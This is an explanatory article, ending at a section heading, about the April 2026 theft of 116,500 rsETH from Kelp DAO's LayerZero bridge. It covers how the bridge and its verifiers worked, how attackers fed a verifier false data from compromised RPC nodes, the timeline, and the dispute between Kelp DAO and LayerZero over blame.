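# The Kelp DAO rsETH bridge theft of April 2026

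## What is rsETH, and how did its bridge work?

rsETH is a cryptocurrency token that represents a share in a pool of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Its issuer is a project called Kelp DAO. The token originates on Ethereum, but in early 2026 people also held and traded it on more than 20 other blockchains. A bridge, meaning software that lets people use a token from one blockchain on another, tied those copies to the originals. On 18 April 2026 an attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, out of that bridge. The weak point was the step at which the bridge decides whether an incoming transfer is genuine.

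### Staking and restaking

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it uses staking to agree on new entries. A person who deposits at least 32 ether can run a validator, which proposes new blocks of transactions and votes on others' blocks. Validators earn ether for following the rules and lose a little ether if they go offline. A validator that provably cheats, for instance by signing two conflicting blocks, faces "slashing", in which the network destroys part of its deposit and expels it. An attacker would need to control most of the staked ether to threaten the ledger. The ethereum.org guide *Earn rewards while securing Ethereum* put the total staked in November 2026 at about 44.15 million ether, or 35% of the supply, earning about 2.5% a year.

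Someone who has less than 32 ether, or doesn't want to run a server, can join a pool. Many pools give depositors a liquid staking token, which they can sell or lend while the ether behind it stays staked.

Restaking pledges that same staked ether a second time. Price feeds, data systems and some token bridges also need validators with something to lose, and a new service would struggle to recruit them from nothing. EigenLayer, the platform that introduced restaking in 2023, connects such services with people who already have ether at stake. Specialist operators usually run the services' software, and the restaker earns a further reward for putting ether behind it. In return the restaker takes on more risk, because each service adds its own grounds for slashing and withdrawals can take longer. Plain staking gets a "low" risk rating, and restaking anything from low to high, in the ethereum.org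 explainer *The Ethereum network secures billions of dollars of value 24/7, 365. How?*

### What a holder of rsETH owns

Someone who restakes by hand has to judge each service, collect rewards in many tokens and pay a transaction fee for every claim, and their ether stays locked up throughout. *rsETH*, the paper in which Kelp DAO introduced the token, presents it as a solution to these problems. A depositor sends ether or a liquid staking token to Kelp DAO's deposit contract. (A contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules.) The contract mints new rsETH in proportion to the value of the deposit, and other Kelp DAO contracts spread the pooled assets over several operators through EigenLayer.

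The holder therefore owns a fraction of the whole pool, with no claim on any particular ether in it. Rewards flow into the pool, so the value of one rsETH in ether tends to rise over time, and slashing would push it down. The dollar values in Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) imply a rate of about 1.07 ether to 1 rsETH. (Aave is a lending service built from contracts, and it becomes important later because the attacker borrowed there.)

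Holders can sell rsETH on a market or redeem it. To redeem it, they return it to Kelp DAO's contracts, which "burn" (destroy) it and pay out the underlying assets at the current exchange rate after a wait.

### Why rsETH spread to so many networks

In its documentation, Kelp DAO describes rsETH as a receipt token and gives lending, borrowing and trading as the reasons to hold it. Much of that activity takes place on cheaper networks than Ethereum, such as Arbitrum, Base and Unichain. Aave ran 23 markets across 20 blockchains, and 11 of those markets listed rsETH or a wrapped version of it.

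Issuers also had reasons to follow users to the cheaper networks. Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking*, studied Renzo, a competitor of Kelp DAO, over 452 days in 2024 and 2025. Renzo averaged 139 users a day on Ethereum and 2,939 on the cheaper networks. In their regression, a 1% increase in the value of Renzo's token on those networks was associated with about 0.08% more revenue. The effect is small and the result is a correlation from one company, but it is consistent with the user counts. They also warned that each additional network adds bridge risk to the risks of restaking.

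The same study counted rsETH on 16 blockchains in October 2025, when Kelp DAO's pool was worth $1.97 billion. The number of blockchains kept growing. Kelp's *Recovering rsETH from Sunset Networks* lists 21 networks, including Unichain, on which the project ended bridging after 15 June 2026. Others stayed in service.

### The escrow and the backing rule

An rsETH token on Ethereum is an entry in a contract there, so it cannot move to Unichain. Instead, the bridge keeps matching records on both networks. Aave's *rsETH (Arbitrum and Base) technical analysis*, a review written before Aave listed the token on those two networks, describes how transfers work in each direction.

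To move rsETH from Ethereum to another blockchain, a holder sends it to an escrow contract, which keeps it. A message then goes to the other blockchain, where a second rsETH contract mints the same number of tokens for the holder. When the holder moves the tokens back, the second contract burns them and sends a message to Ethereum, where the escrow releases the same number of originals. A transfer between two blockchains other than Ethereum burns tokens on one and mints them on the other, without changing the escrow's balance.

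The locking matters because without it the owner could spend the same token twice, once on each blockchain, as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Kelp DAO bridge hacked for $292 million* (2026) points out. From this follows the rule on which every bridged token depends:

*rsETH in the escrow on Ethereum ≥ total rsETH minted on all other networks*

Legitimate transfers keep bridged rsETH backed because they change the escrowed amount and the minted supply equally. Locking 10 rsETH and minting 10 raises both by 10, and burning 10 and releasing 10 lowers both by 10. Aave counted 116,723 rsETH in the escrow one block before the theft.

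A single escrow served all the networks. LayerZero's documentation requires this for this type of token, because several escrows would split the locked tokens between them and one could run short when a holder tried to withdraw. The same pool of tokens therefore backed bridged rsETH on every network. A false release on the route from Unichain could draw on tokens that people had locked when they moved rsETH to Arbitrum or Base, and would leave bridged rsETH on every network short of backing. Kelp DAO's staking deposits directly back rsETH on Ethereum itself, which does not rely on the escrow.

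Some people acquired rsETH on another network without using Ethereum. On Base, they could deposit ether and immediately receive wrapped rsETH, up to a limit of 500 rsETH a day. Kelp DAO later moved the ether to Ethereum, used it to mint rsETH there and sent that rsETH over the bridge. These holders depended on the escrow, as did everyone else who held wrapped rsETH.

Yield.xyz, a provider of staking integrations, supports redeeming rsETH for ether on Ethereum but not on Base, Optimism or Arbitrum, so holders on those networks have an ordinary reason to bridge their rsETH back to Ethereum.

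### The LayerZero protocol and LayerZero Labs

The rsETH contracts exchanged messages through LayerZero, a system for sending information between blockchains. "LayerZero" refers to both a set of contracts and a company, and the later argument over blame depends on the difference between them.

The LayerZero protocol is a set of contracts. Each supported blockchain has an Endpoint, through which applications such as Kelp DAO's bridge send and receive messages. According to LayerZero Labs' report on the theft (2026), nobody, including the company, can upgrade, pause or modify an Endpoint. The Endpoint relies on a Message Library, a contract that stores each application's security settings and checks whether incoming messages satisfy them. Developers can add new libraries but cannot alter or remove old ones.

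LayerZero Labs develops the protocol and runs services around it, including one of the verifiers described below. It also controls the default security settings, which apply to any application that has not chosen its own. LayerZero's documentation tells developers to treat these defaults as placeholders, because most name LayerZero Labs as a required verifier and all use it to deliver messages.

So a break-in at LayerZero Labs is possible without any flaw in the protocol's contracts. The company has an obvious interest in stressing this, but its description of the contracts is easy to check because their code is public.

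### Verifiers and the nodes they read

A verifier is a service that runs outside any blockchain. It watches for messages on one blockchain, decides whether each is real and final, and signs a statement to that effect, called an attestation, for use on another blockchain. LayerZero calls such a service a "decentralized verifier network", or DVN, which can mislead because a single company may run all of it. The LayerZero Labs verifier, for example, consists of several signing servers, and the company holds all their keys. Anyone can set up a verifier. Companies that have done so include Google Cloud and Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary.

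A verifier checks what has happened on a blockchain by querying RPC nodes, which are servers that run the blockchain's software and return data about its state, such as whether a given transaction took place. A verifier can run its own nodes, buy access from outside providers, or do both. It relies entirely on these nodes for information about the blockchain, so if they all return the same false answer, it can sign a false statement with genuine keys.

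A verifier also has to wait, because blockchains occasionally replace their newest blocks, and a message in one of those blocks could disappear. Each application sets how many more blocks must follow before its verifiers may treat a message as final.

At LayerZero Labs, one program holds the keys and signs, and another gathers the signatures and submits them to the destination blockchain. The second program has no keys, so an intruder who controlled it could delay messages or divert the verifier's fees but could not forge an attestation. Once a message has enough attestations, a third service, the executor, delivers it.

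### Channels, required verifiers and optional verifiers

LayerZero lets each application choose its own verifiers for each channel, whereas many bridges have a single group of verifiers that every application shares. A channel is the path between two particular contracts, such as the escrow on Ethereum and the rsETH contract on Unichain. The escrow and the rsETH contract on Arbitrum form another channel. Each channel has its own message numbering and security settings, and the settings for the two directions are separate. An application can therefore require stricter verification for transfers from Unichain to Ethereum than for transfers the other way. For each direction, the sending settings on one blockchain must match the receiving settings on the other, or the configuration is invalid.

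For each channel and direction, the application lists required verifiers and can also list optional ones and set a threshold for them. Every required verifier and at least the threshold number of optional ones must attest to the same message. LayerZero's *Explaining Decentralized Verifier Networks* gives the example of one required verifier plus any three of five optional ones.

Two simple settings matter for the Kelp DAO case:

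- Under 1-of-1, the application names one required verifier and no optional ones. A forger has to deceive or take over that verifier only, whether through its keys, its servers or the RPC nodes it reads.
- Under 2-of-2, the application names two required verifiers and no optional ones. A forger has to succeed against both at the same time.

Requiring more verifiers can make a channel less reliable. Under 2-of-2, if either verifier goes offline, every message on the channel stalls until it returns, according to LayerZero's configuration guide. Optional verifiers with a threshold reduce this risk because one can substitute for another. The number of verifiers alone also doesn't determine how well an application is protected. LayerZero's *Cross-Chain Bridge Security* (2026) warns that verifiers with the same operator, software or infrastructure provider may fail together. For example, two verifiers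 that query the same RPC nodes would both accept the same false answer.

On 18 April 2026 the route from Unichain to Ethereum used 1-of-1, and the one verifier was the one that LayerZero Labs runs.

### An honest transfer, step by step

Suppose a holder has 10 rsETH on Unichain and wants to redeem them for ether, and so needs them on Ethereum.

1. The holder calls the "send" function of the rsETH contract on Unichain. The contract checks that the holder's balance covers 10 rsETH and burns that amount. The supply of bridged rsETH falls by 10.

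2. The same contract hands a message to the Endpoint on Unichain, with the instruction to release 10 rsETH on Ethereum to the holder's address. The Endpoint gives the message the next number in the channel's sequence and publishes it in Unichain's ledger. Nothing has changed on Ethereum yet.

3. Each verifier that Kelp DAO has named for the channel queries its RPC nodes about Unichain. It checks that the message is in the ledger and waits for the set number of further blocks. It does not need to inspect the burn separately, because the rsETH contract sends a message only after burning the tokens. If all is in order, the verifier signs an attestation to the message's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message.

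4. The verifier submits its signatures to its own contract on Ethereum. That contract checks them against a list of registered signers and passes the attestation on to the Message Library.

5. The Message Library compares the attestations it has received with Kelp DAO's setting for the channel. Under 2-of-2 it needs matching attestations from both verifiers, and under 1-of-1 a single one is enough. Once the setting is satisfied, anyone may commit the message to Ethereum's Endpoint, though usually the executor does it.

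6. The executor triggers delivery to the escrow. The escrow checks that the sender named in the message is the rsETH contract on Unichain that Kelp DAO has registered as its counterpart, and then transfers 10 rsETH to the holder. Its balance falls by 10, which matches the burn in step 1, and the backing rule still holds.

The verifiers compare the message with Unichain's ledger only in step 3, on their servers, outside both blockchains. The checks on Ethereum all use information already there: the list of signers, Kelp DAO's settings, and the address of the registered counterpart. The sender check in step 6 adds no independent protection, because the sender's address is part of the message and a forged message can contain the correct address.

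Other designs narrow this gap. In a bridge with a "light client", the destination blockchain checks the evidence that the source blockchain's validators agreed on an event. LayerZero rates the assurance from this design as high, but the design as slower and more expensive. Kelp DAO's bridge relied on signed statements instead. The escrow could check that the right party had signed the message attributed to Unichain, but it could not read Unichain's ledger to check whether anyone there had sent the message or burned any rsETH.

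## What happened on 18 April 2026?

At 17:35 UTC on Saturday 18 April 2026, the escrow on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH in response to a forged message from Unichain. LayerZero Labs' verifier had signed the message after reading false data from its RPC nodes. Kelp DAO paused its contracts about 46 minutes later and blocked a second release of 40,000 rsETH, but the first had left only 223 rsETH in the escrow.

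### The timeline

Ethereum records a time for every block. The release is in block 24,908,285, which dates from 18 April, though some secondary reports date the theft to 17 or 19 April. In the table below, times with seconds are block times compiled in *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), an unsigned online dashboard. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) gives the times of the pause, the last failed attempt and Kelp DAO's announcement. Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026) gives the time of Aave's freeze.

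| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:33:35 | The verifier's attestation to the forged message arrives on Ethereum |
| 17:35:11 | The attacker commits the message to Ethereum's Endpoint |
| 17:35:35 | The escrow releases 116,500 rsETH to the attacker |
| 18:21 | Kelp DAO pauses its main contracts |
| 18:23:11 | Kelp DAO freezes the address that received the rsETH |
| 18:25:47 | The verifier's attestation to a second forged message, for 40,000 rsETH, arrives |
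| 18:26:35 | The first attempt to deliver the second message fails |
| 18:28 | Another attempt to deliver it fails |
| 18:52 | Aave starts to freeze its rsETH markets |
| 20:10 | Kelp DAO makes its first public statement |

The attacker committed and delivered the first message from an ordinary account funded about ten hours earlier through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where deposits came from.

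LayerZero has published two start times for the flood of traffic that cut the verifier off from honest RPC nodes. The *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), issued the day after the theft, put the flood between 10:20 and 11:40 Pacific time (17:20 to 18:40 UTC). The *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), issued in May, moved the start to 16:30 UTC. If the original end time is right, the flood continued for 19 minutes after Kelp DAO's pause, which would help explain why the verifier signed another forged message at 18:25.

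### The missing burn on Unichain

Unichain did not have enough rsETH for the burn that this message implied. The pseudonymous researcher Banteg, whom Aave thanked for help with its incident report, found only about 49 rsETH there. Rekt's *KelpDao*, which draws on Banteg's work, puts the figure at 49.26. On Unichain's ledger, the total supply was 49.259532 rsETH both just before and just after the forged message appeared. The attacker took about 2,365 times that amount from the escrow.

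The message numbers don't match either. Aave reported that Unichain's Endpoint had sent 307 messages on this channel, yet Ethereum accepted a message numbered 308. Message 307 was a real transfer of 0.006 rsETH two days earlier, with a burn on Unichain and an equal release on Ethereum. Message 308 has no corresponding burn or record of sending on Unichain.

### Early diagnoses that proved wrong

The analytics firm D2 Finance at first said the attacker had used a stolen key on the source chain to take over a genuine Kelp DAO contract, U.Today reported. This was a reasonable guess, because the forged message named Kelp DAO's registered contract on Unichain as its sender. But a hijacked contract would still have had to send its message through Unichain's Endpoint, which would have raised the count there to 308, and the count stayed at 307.

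D2 Finance also said that the flaw was not in LayerZero's infrastructure. The protocol's contracts worked as designed, but the false data came from servers that LayerZero Labs ran.

Theft of the verifier's signing keys is harder to rule out from the ledger, because a thief with those keys could have attested to anything. In its first statement, LayerZero denied that the keys had been stolen. In May it reported that forensic analysis had found no evidence that anyone had copied them. The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant contributed to that report.

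Other specialists described the cause similarly. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis called the theft "not a smart contract vulnerability" and blamed compromised RPC nodes, according to Crypto News Australia's *KelpDAO Blames LayerZero for $292M Exploit, Plans Chainlink-Powered Relaunch*. OpenZeppelin, which audits contracts, described a message with no corresponding transaction on Unichain.

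### The pause and the blocked second release

At 18:21 Kelp DAO's emergency signers paused deposits, withdrawals, the price feed and the rsETH token itself. Two minutes later another Kelp DAO account, which needs three people's signatures, barred the receiving address from transferring or accepting rsETH for 24 hours. The attacker had already emptied that address, moving the 116,500 rsETH to seven others within minutes of the theft, so the freeze recovered nothing from the first release.

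The freeze mattered for the second forged message, which named the frozen address as its recipient. The error on Ethereum's ledger refers to this freeze, and Aave also gives it as the reason the deliveries failed. The Block instead took the failed deliveries as a sign that the pause had worked. The pause also covered the rsETH token and might have been enough by itself, but the contract checked for the freeze first.

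The first release had left 223 rsETH in the escrow. The attacker then sent about 39,743 of the stolen rsETH to Arbitrum over the same bridge, which locked them in the escrow as it would for any customer. By 18:26 the escrow held about 40,357 rsETH, enough to cover the demand for 40,000. A successful second release would have returned those tokens to the attacker, who would also have kept the copies on Arbitrum.

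Meir Dolev, co-founder of the security firm Cyvers, said Kelp DAO had been three minutes from losing another $100 million, according to Coin360. The ledger supports this, showing that the first delivery attempt came 3 minutes and 24 seconds after the freeze.

### One more forged message, or two?

Kelp DAO and LayerZero disagree about how much the verifier approved that day. In a memo that Cryptonewz (2026) covered on 5 May, Kelp DAO set out its case against LayerZero. It said that the verifier had signed two additional forged transactions, worth over $100 million, before Kelp DAO's pause halted them, according to CryptoPotato's *After Disputing LayerZero Claims, KelpDAO Prepares Chainlink CCIP Migration* (2026). LayerZero's report later that month states: "No other OApps, channels or transactions were compromised." (OApps are applications built on the protocol.)

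Ethereum's ledger contains another forged message, numbered 309, with a valid attestation from LayerZero Labs' verifier. On a plain reading, this contradicts LayerZero's statement about transactions, which holds only if "compromised" means that money left the escrow. The message fits better with LayerZero's April statement that the verifier had confirmed "transactions", in the plural, that never took place. LayerZero's claim about the other channels is better supported, because message 309 used the same channel as the first and the source network's message count matched Ethereum's on ten other routes into the escrow.

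Kelp DAO's count of two is doubtful as well. The deliveries that failed at 18:26 and 18:28 carried the same message, so they were two failed transactions but only one forged message. The value also suggests a single message, since 40,000 rsETH at about $2,500 each is $100 million, and two such messages would have been worth twice that. In its first detailed statement after the theft, Kelp described one "phantom packet" for 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million. Chainalysis gave the same amount and value, according to Crypto News Australia. The difference between $95 million and $100 million probably comes from the price used.

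The order of events also differs from Kelp DAO's account. The attestation to message 309 reached Ethereum more than four minutes after the pause. The ledger does not rule out that the verifier signed another forged message and nobody submitted the signature.

Kelp DAO also complained that the bridging infrastructure stayed active after Kelp had detected and reported the problem. The verifier did keep signing messages for this channel after the pause. Whether LayerZero Labs should have stopped it by then depends on when Kelp reported the problem, which the ledger does not show.

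### Public warnings and freezes elsewhere

A commentator posting as Vladimir S. gave the first public warning and put the loss at "over $100M". Rekt places that post an hour and a half before Kelp DAO's announcement, or at about 18:40, so Kelp DAO had probably acted before the warning. The security firm PeckShield posted a link to the transaction 36 minutes after the warning. The pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT then raised the estimate to more than $280 million and listed six of the attacker's addresses.

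At 20:10, Kelp DAO publicly reported "suspicious cross-chain activity involving rsETH" but gave no amount. It said it had paused rsETH contracts on Ethereum and several other networks and was investigating with LayerZero, Unichain and its auditors.

Aave started freezing rsETH at 18:52, 77 minutes after the theft. The freeze stopped new deposits of rsETH and new loans against it but left existing loans in place, and the attacker had already borrowed heavily from Aave. Aave's token fell about 10% that day.

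Lido and Ethena also paused markets involving rsETH, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great. Overnight, other projects paused their bridges while they checked their verifiers. Their tokens were unrelated to Kelp DAO but also used LayerZero to move between networks. *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* counts more than 20 projects that had paused by about 02:00 on 19 April. The hour is approximate because the times in its table of projects are unreliable (it puts Aave's freeze ten hours before the theft).

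### How much did the attacker take?

Aave gave the supply of rsETH as 629,689 tokens, and 116,500 ÷ 629,689 is 18.5%. Most reports round this to 18%.

Sources agree on the number of tokens stolen but differ on their dollar value because the price of rsETH was moving. A $10 difference in the token price changes the total by nearly $1.2 million. The usual figure of $292 million implies about $2,506 per token, and LayerZero's first estimate of $290 million implies $2,489. The dashboard's figure of $293.56 million uses the 17:59 UTC price of $2,519.82. Cyvers put the loss at $293.7 million. The values in Aave's report of 20 April imply about $2,473 per token, which would make the loss $288 million.

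DeFi United (2026), the coalition formed to restore rsETH's backing, mistakenly wrote in a recovery document that the attacker had extracted a much larger amount, 152,577 rsETH. Aave's report gives that number as the total bridged rsETH in existence on 20 April, and the escrow never held that much.

### The effect on holders on other networks

Aave's figures imply that about 112,400 bridged rsETH existed before the theft, so the escrow's 116,723 rsETH satisfied the backing rule with a surplus of roughly 4,300. After the theft, the escrow held 223 rsETH, enough to back about 0.2% of the bridged supply.

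People who held rsETH on Arbitrum, Base or Mantle still had the same number of tokens, but they could no longer be sure of exchanging them for the originals on Ethereum. The networks shared one escrow, so the loss affected holders on all of them. If the bridge had stayed open, the first few people to withdraw would have emptied the escrow, and everyone else would have had to wait for someone to refill it.

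On 20 April Aave calculated that the escrow's backing had risen to 40,373 rsETH, enough to cover 26.46% of the 152,577 bridged tokens. Most of the apparent improvement came from the attacker's own transfers to Arbitrum, which had raised the backing and the number of bridged tokens by the same amount. The shortfall remained 112,204 rsETH.

Holders on Ethereum were in a better position because the attacker had not touched the staking deposits behind their tokens. But the stolen rsETH was also genuine and carried the same claim on those deposits, so the deposits could not also cover every bridged token in full. Kelp DAO could have spread the shortfall over all holders or left it with those on the other networks, and on 20 April it had not announced a choice.

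### Where the theft ranks in 2026

At the usual valuation, the Kelp DAO theft was the largest of the year so far from decentralized finance (DeFi), meaning financial services that run on contracts. The loss was some $7 million more than the roughly $285 million that Drift, a service on the Solana blockchain, had lost on 1 April. Web3 Is Going Just Great and The Block's *LayerZero says North Korea's Lazarus likely behind Kelp DAO exploit* both ranked Kelp DAO's loss first for the year. stock3's *The KelpDAO Hack* lists the Kelp DAO and Drift thefts among the ten largest in DeFi's history.

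The Kelp theft was larger than Drift when the tokens are valued at the time of the theft, but not when rsETH is valued below about $2,446. By 22 April, rsETH had fallen to $2,253, making the stolen tokens worth $263 million.

These rankings all date from April, and there is no confirmed ranking for the year as of December. The Block has since promoted a video in which the head of Bitget, a cryptocurrency exchange, discusses a "$350M hack". If that hack took place in 2026, the Kelp DAO theft was not the year's largest in cryptocurrency, though it could still be the largest from DeFi.

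## How was the verifier made to approve a transfer that never happened?

The attacker falsified the data the verifier read. According to LayerZero Labs, the intrusion began on a developer's laptop in March 2026 and reached two of the company's own RPC nodes in mid-April. On the day of the theft, the attacker, whom investigators link to North Korea, also flooded the outside nodes that were still returning correct data. The verifier was left with only false information about Unichain, so it signed a statement confirming a transfer that had never happened.

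Almost all of this account comes from LayerZero Labs, which has a stake in the argument over blame. It published a short statement on 19 April, an update on 8 May and a full report on 18 May. Kelp DAO's company, Evercrest Technologies, accepts the outline. Evercrest sued LayerZero in September, and The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero* (2026) reports that the court filing also traces the break-in to a deceived LayerZero developer. This is weak confirmation because Evercrest may well have learned that detail from the May report.

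### From a laptop to two nodes

On 6 March an attacker tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into downloading a code project containing malware. According to LayerZero's May report, the whole episode took no more than about seven minutes and was over by shortly after 13:00 UTC. The developer belonged to the team that ran the company's RPC nodes, so the attacker probably chose the victim deliberately. Threat-detection software on the developer's laptop missed the infection.

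The attacker could now control the laptop remotely and copy the developer's login sessions. When people log in to an online service, it issues them a temporary key so that they don't have to prove their identity again with every click. Anyone who copies the key can pose as its owner. LayerZero Labs required a second proof of identity at login, but someone using a copied session doesn't have to log in. The company's list of later repairs shows that it also used to check an employee's device only at login, which would explain why the session kept working for the attacker.

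The first recorded use of the stolen sessions was on 30 March, 24 days after the infection. Until 16 April the attacker explored the company's cloud systems, read its code repositories and set up more ways to get back in. LayerZero's investigators later found no attempt to insert code into those repositories and no sign of a break-in beyond the systems that ran the RPC nodes. Between 16 and 18 April the attacker reached the nodes and altered the programs running on two of them.

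The two nodes ran in separate clusters in different regions, which helps if one data centre loses power but does little against an intruder with access to both. According to the repairs list, developers no longer have administrator-level access to the RPC systems, which implies that they had it in April. In its first statement, LayerZero had said that it followed "least privilege", the principle of giving people only the access they need, and credited this with keeping the attacker out of the verifier's signing servers. It may well have followed the principle for those servers, but it is hard to see how it did so for the nodes.

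### Cutting off the honest sources

The attacker controlled two of the nodes that the verifier read from, but the verifier also read from outside RPC providers, which still returned Unichain's real data. On 18 April the attacker flooded these providers with traffic until they stopped responding. The verifier's software then automatically switched to the two nodes that the attacker had altered, which were still responding.

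Engineers call this kind of switch "failover" and use it to keep a service running through an outage. It is usually the right choice for a price chart or a wallet display, but it is risky for a service that approves withdrawals, because an attacker who can't corrupt an honest source may still be able to stop it from responding. If the verifier had stopped signing when the outside providers stopped responding, the forged transfer would have stalled, along with legitimate transfers from Unichain.

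Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026), a security firm's analysis from two days after the theft, concluded that the verifier could sign without independent data sources having to agree. LayerZero's April statement says the attacker compromised a "quorum" of the nodes, so some rule about agreement probably existed. If so, two nodes controlled by the same company could satisfy it once the others were offline.

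It is unclear how many outside sources the attacker had to disable. Kelp described one, a third node alongside the two that LayerZero hosted. LayerZero's May report also mentions one provider in its summary, but its detailed account uses the plural. OAK Research's *KelpDAO Hack* (2026) guessed, without giving a reason, that the target was QuickNode, a commercial provider. The number matters for judging the verifier's protection, since one outside source is much easier to disable than four or five.

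### A message that did not exist yet

The altered nodes gave the verifier a message numbered 308 that ordered the release of 116,500 rsETH. Unichain's real ledger had only reached message 307.

SQD, a blockchain data company, compared the two ledgers in *The KelpDAO rsETH bridge exploit, reproduced from onchain data* (2026) and found that a real message 308 left Unichain at 06:13 UTC on 19 April, 12 hours and 38 minutes after the escrow had paid out on the forged one. The real message carried 0.001 rsETH. Ethereum had already accepted a message with that number, and the transfer had still not arrived by late August.

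There was no genuine transfer, so the attacker could not have intercepted one and changed the amount. The forged amount was also implausibly large for this route. By late August 2026, the rsETH contract on Unichain had sent a total of about 30,479 rsETH to Ethereum, and the forged transfer was for nearly four times that amount.

### Why monitoring saw nothing

The altered nodes returned false data to the verifier and correct data to every other computer. Scan, LayerZero's public website for looking up messages, received the correct data and fed it to the company's internal monitoring. Staff querying the nodes from another machine would also have found nothing wrong.

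To catch this, the company would have had to compare what the verifier was receiving with what other observers received at the same moment. In May, LayerZero wrote that it was developing alerts based on such comparisons.

The flood was harder to hide. LayerZero included graphs in its April statement of the traffic hitting an outside provider and of its own systems' attempts to reach that provider, so at least some of the company's systems recorded the provider's trouble as it happened. LayerZero has not said whether this set off an alarm or whether anyone was watching on a Saturday morning in California. Losing a data provider is common and wouldn't by itself suggest a theft, but it seems like a good reason to stop and investigate when a single verifier protects a large escrow.

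Outside observers had about two minutes between when the forged message's attestation reached Ethereum and when the escrow paid out. That left people very little time to act, but Hypernative, which sells monitoring, argued that an automated system could have noticed that Unichain had no matching message and paused the escrow before delivery. The firm reported detecting the theft in the same Ethereum block as the release, when the tokens had already left the escrow.

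### Why valid signatures were no protection

The LayerZero Labs verifier has three signers, and its contract on Ethereum requires signatures from two of them. Hypernative found that two signed the forged message. Ethereum's ledger shows no change to the list of signers or to the two-signature rule, so the attacker had not added a signer of their own.

Requiring two signatures protects against the theft of a single key. It would also protect against bad data if each signer read Unichain data independently. But according to LayerZero, the entire signing service was by then reading only from compromised sources, so the second signature did not provide an independent check.

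A digital signature proves that someone with the right key approved a text and that nobody has altered it since. Both were true here, but a signature doesn't prove that the text is accurate. LayerZero acknowledged in May that the design of the signing service assumed its nodes were honest.

### The five layers of defence

In the May report, LayerZero divides the bridge's protection into five layers and judges each one. It assigns most of the layers to the "DVN operator", which in this case was LayerZero Labs.

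| Layer | Responsible, according to LayerZero | Outcome on 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verifiers | The application (Kelp DAO) | Failed |
| Confirmation depth | The verifier's operator (LayerZero Labs) | Made irrelevant |
| Custody of signing keys | The verifier's operator (LayerZero Labs) | Held |
| Protection of the verifier's data | The verifier's operator (LayerZero Labs) | Failed |
| On-chain signature check | The contract | Held |

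**Number of verifiers.** Kelp DAO's setting required only one verifier, so no other verifier had to confirm the transfer. How the setting came about is disputed. The table makes this layer look more like Kelp DAO's sole responsibility than LayerZero's update of 8 May had, ten days earlier. In that update, LayerZero (2026) admitted that it had made a mistake by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions and that it had not policed what the verifier was securing. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* noted that the company had previously resisted this point.

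On this route the verifier waited for 42 further blocks, or about 42 seconds, before it treated a message as final. Hypernative criticized that as too short, because Unichain's operator could in principle still replace blocks of that age. The criticism is fair but has little to do with this theft, because a node that can invent a message can also invent the blocks that follow it. At most, a longer wait would have forced the attacker to keep the outside providers offline for longer. LayerZero's choice of responsible party is also questionable. The operator waits, but the application sets the number of blocks, and LayerZero's guidance in both May documents tells applications to choose it carefully.

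LayerZero's conclusion about custody of the signing keys rests mainly on its forensic investigation, but the way the attack was carried out also supports it. A thief with two of the three keys could have signed the forged message directly and would not have needed to alter nodes or flood anyone with traffic.

**Protection of the verifier's data.** The attacker defeated both halves of this protection by altering the inside nodes and stopping the outside ones from responding, which let the false information in. LayerZero counts "payload validation", meaning checks on a message's contents, as part of this layer but does not describe any such check. Comparing the claimed burn with Unichain's total supply of rsETH might have exposed the forgery, but only if the supply figure came from a source the attacker had not compromised, because the altered nodes could have returned a false one.

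The on-chain contract compared the signatures with its list of signers, and they matched. The check held in the sense that it worked as written, and the attacker had no reason to defeat it. Naming the contract as the responsible party is odd, since a program can't be answerable for anything. LayerZero says each verifier's contract belongs to the company that operates the verifier.

The two layers that held guard against stolen or forged signatures, and this attack used genuine ones. The count of five is also a little arbitrary. LayerZero says the table summarizes the five layers discussed in its text, but the text omits confirmation depth and treats the protocol's contracts and the verifier's contract as separate layers.

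### How LayerZero's account changed between April and May

The two main accounts agree that two altered nodes gave false answers only to the verifier, and that a flood of traffic knocked the honest sources offline. The accounts differ in three ways.

The most important difference is that the April statement does not mention the deceived developer. LayerZero wrote only that the attacker had obtained the list of nodes the verifier used and had compromised two of them, without explaining how. OAK Research pointed out the gap two days later and argued that such deep access pointed to an earlier unreported break-in, a breach of the system for installing software, or an insider. The May report confirmed that there had been an earlier break-in. It moved the start of the attack from 18 April back to 6 March and traced it to an employee's laptop, so the company had six weeks in which it might have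 noticed.

The omission also made the company's defences look better than they were. The April statement lists threat-detection software on every device among LayerZero's protections, but the May report discloses that this software missed the infection that began the attack. The omission may have been innocent, since LayerZero published the April statement one day after the theft and may not yet have known about the laptop. It might still have been wiser to withhold the list until the company knew how the attack had begun.

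The second difference is how the attacker compromised the nodes. In April, LayerZero wrote that the attacker had replaced the node software with a malicious version. By May, the finding was that the attacker had altered the programs in memory while they were running. The effect on the verifier was the same, but the distinction matters to defenders. A company can detect replaced software by comparing the files on its servers with the originals, but that comparison would miss a change made only in memory.

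The third change is to the start time of the flood, which moved from 17:20 to 16:30 UTC. The verifier's attestation reached Ethereum at about 17:34, so LayerZero Labs had about 14 minutes on the first account, and more than an hour on the second, to notice that its outside sources were failing. Fourteen minutes is not long for staff to diagnose a fault at the weekend, but a delay of more than an hour is harder to excuse. The May report gives the new time without mentioning the old one, so the change may be a correction or may just reflect a different idea of when the flood began.

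Kelp DAO also objects to LayerZero's term for the attack, "RPC spoofing". In its memo of 5 May, Kelp argued that the term played down what had happened, CryptoPotato reported. yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* quotes the memo's own description, an "infrastructure failure" at LayerZero. The report that LayerZero published two weeks later mostly supports Kelp's objection. It describes an intruder who held an employee's sessions, read the company's code and spent more than two weeks exploring its cloud systems, which is much more than spoofing a node. But the evidence in the report still confines the damage to the RPC systems, and nothing made public since shows that the attacker got into the signing servers.

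### Did the protocol function "exactly as intended"?

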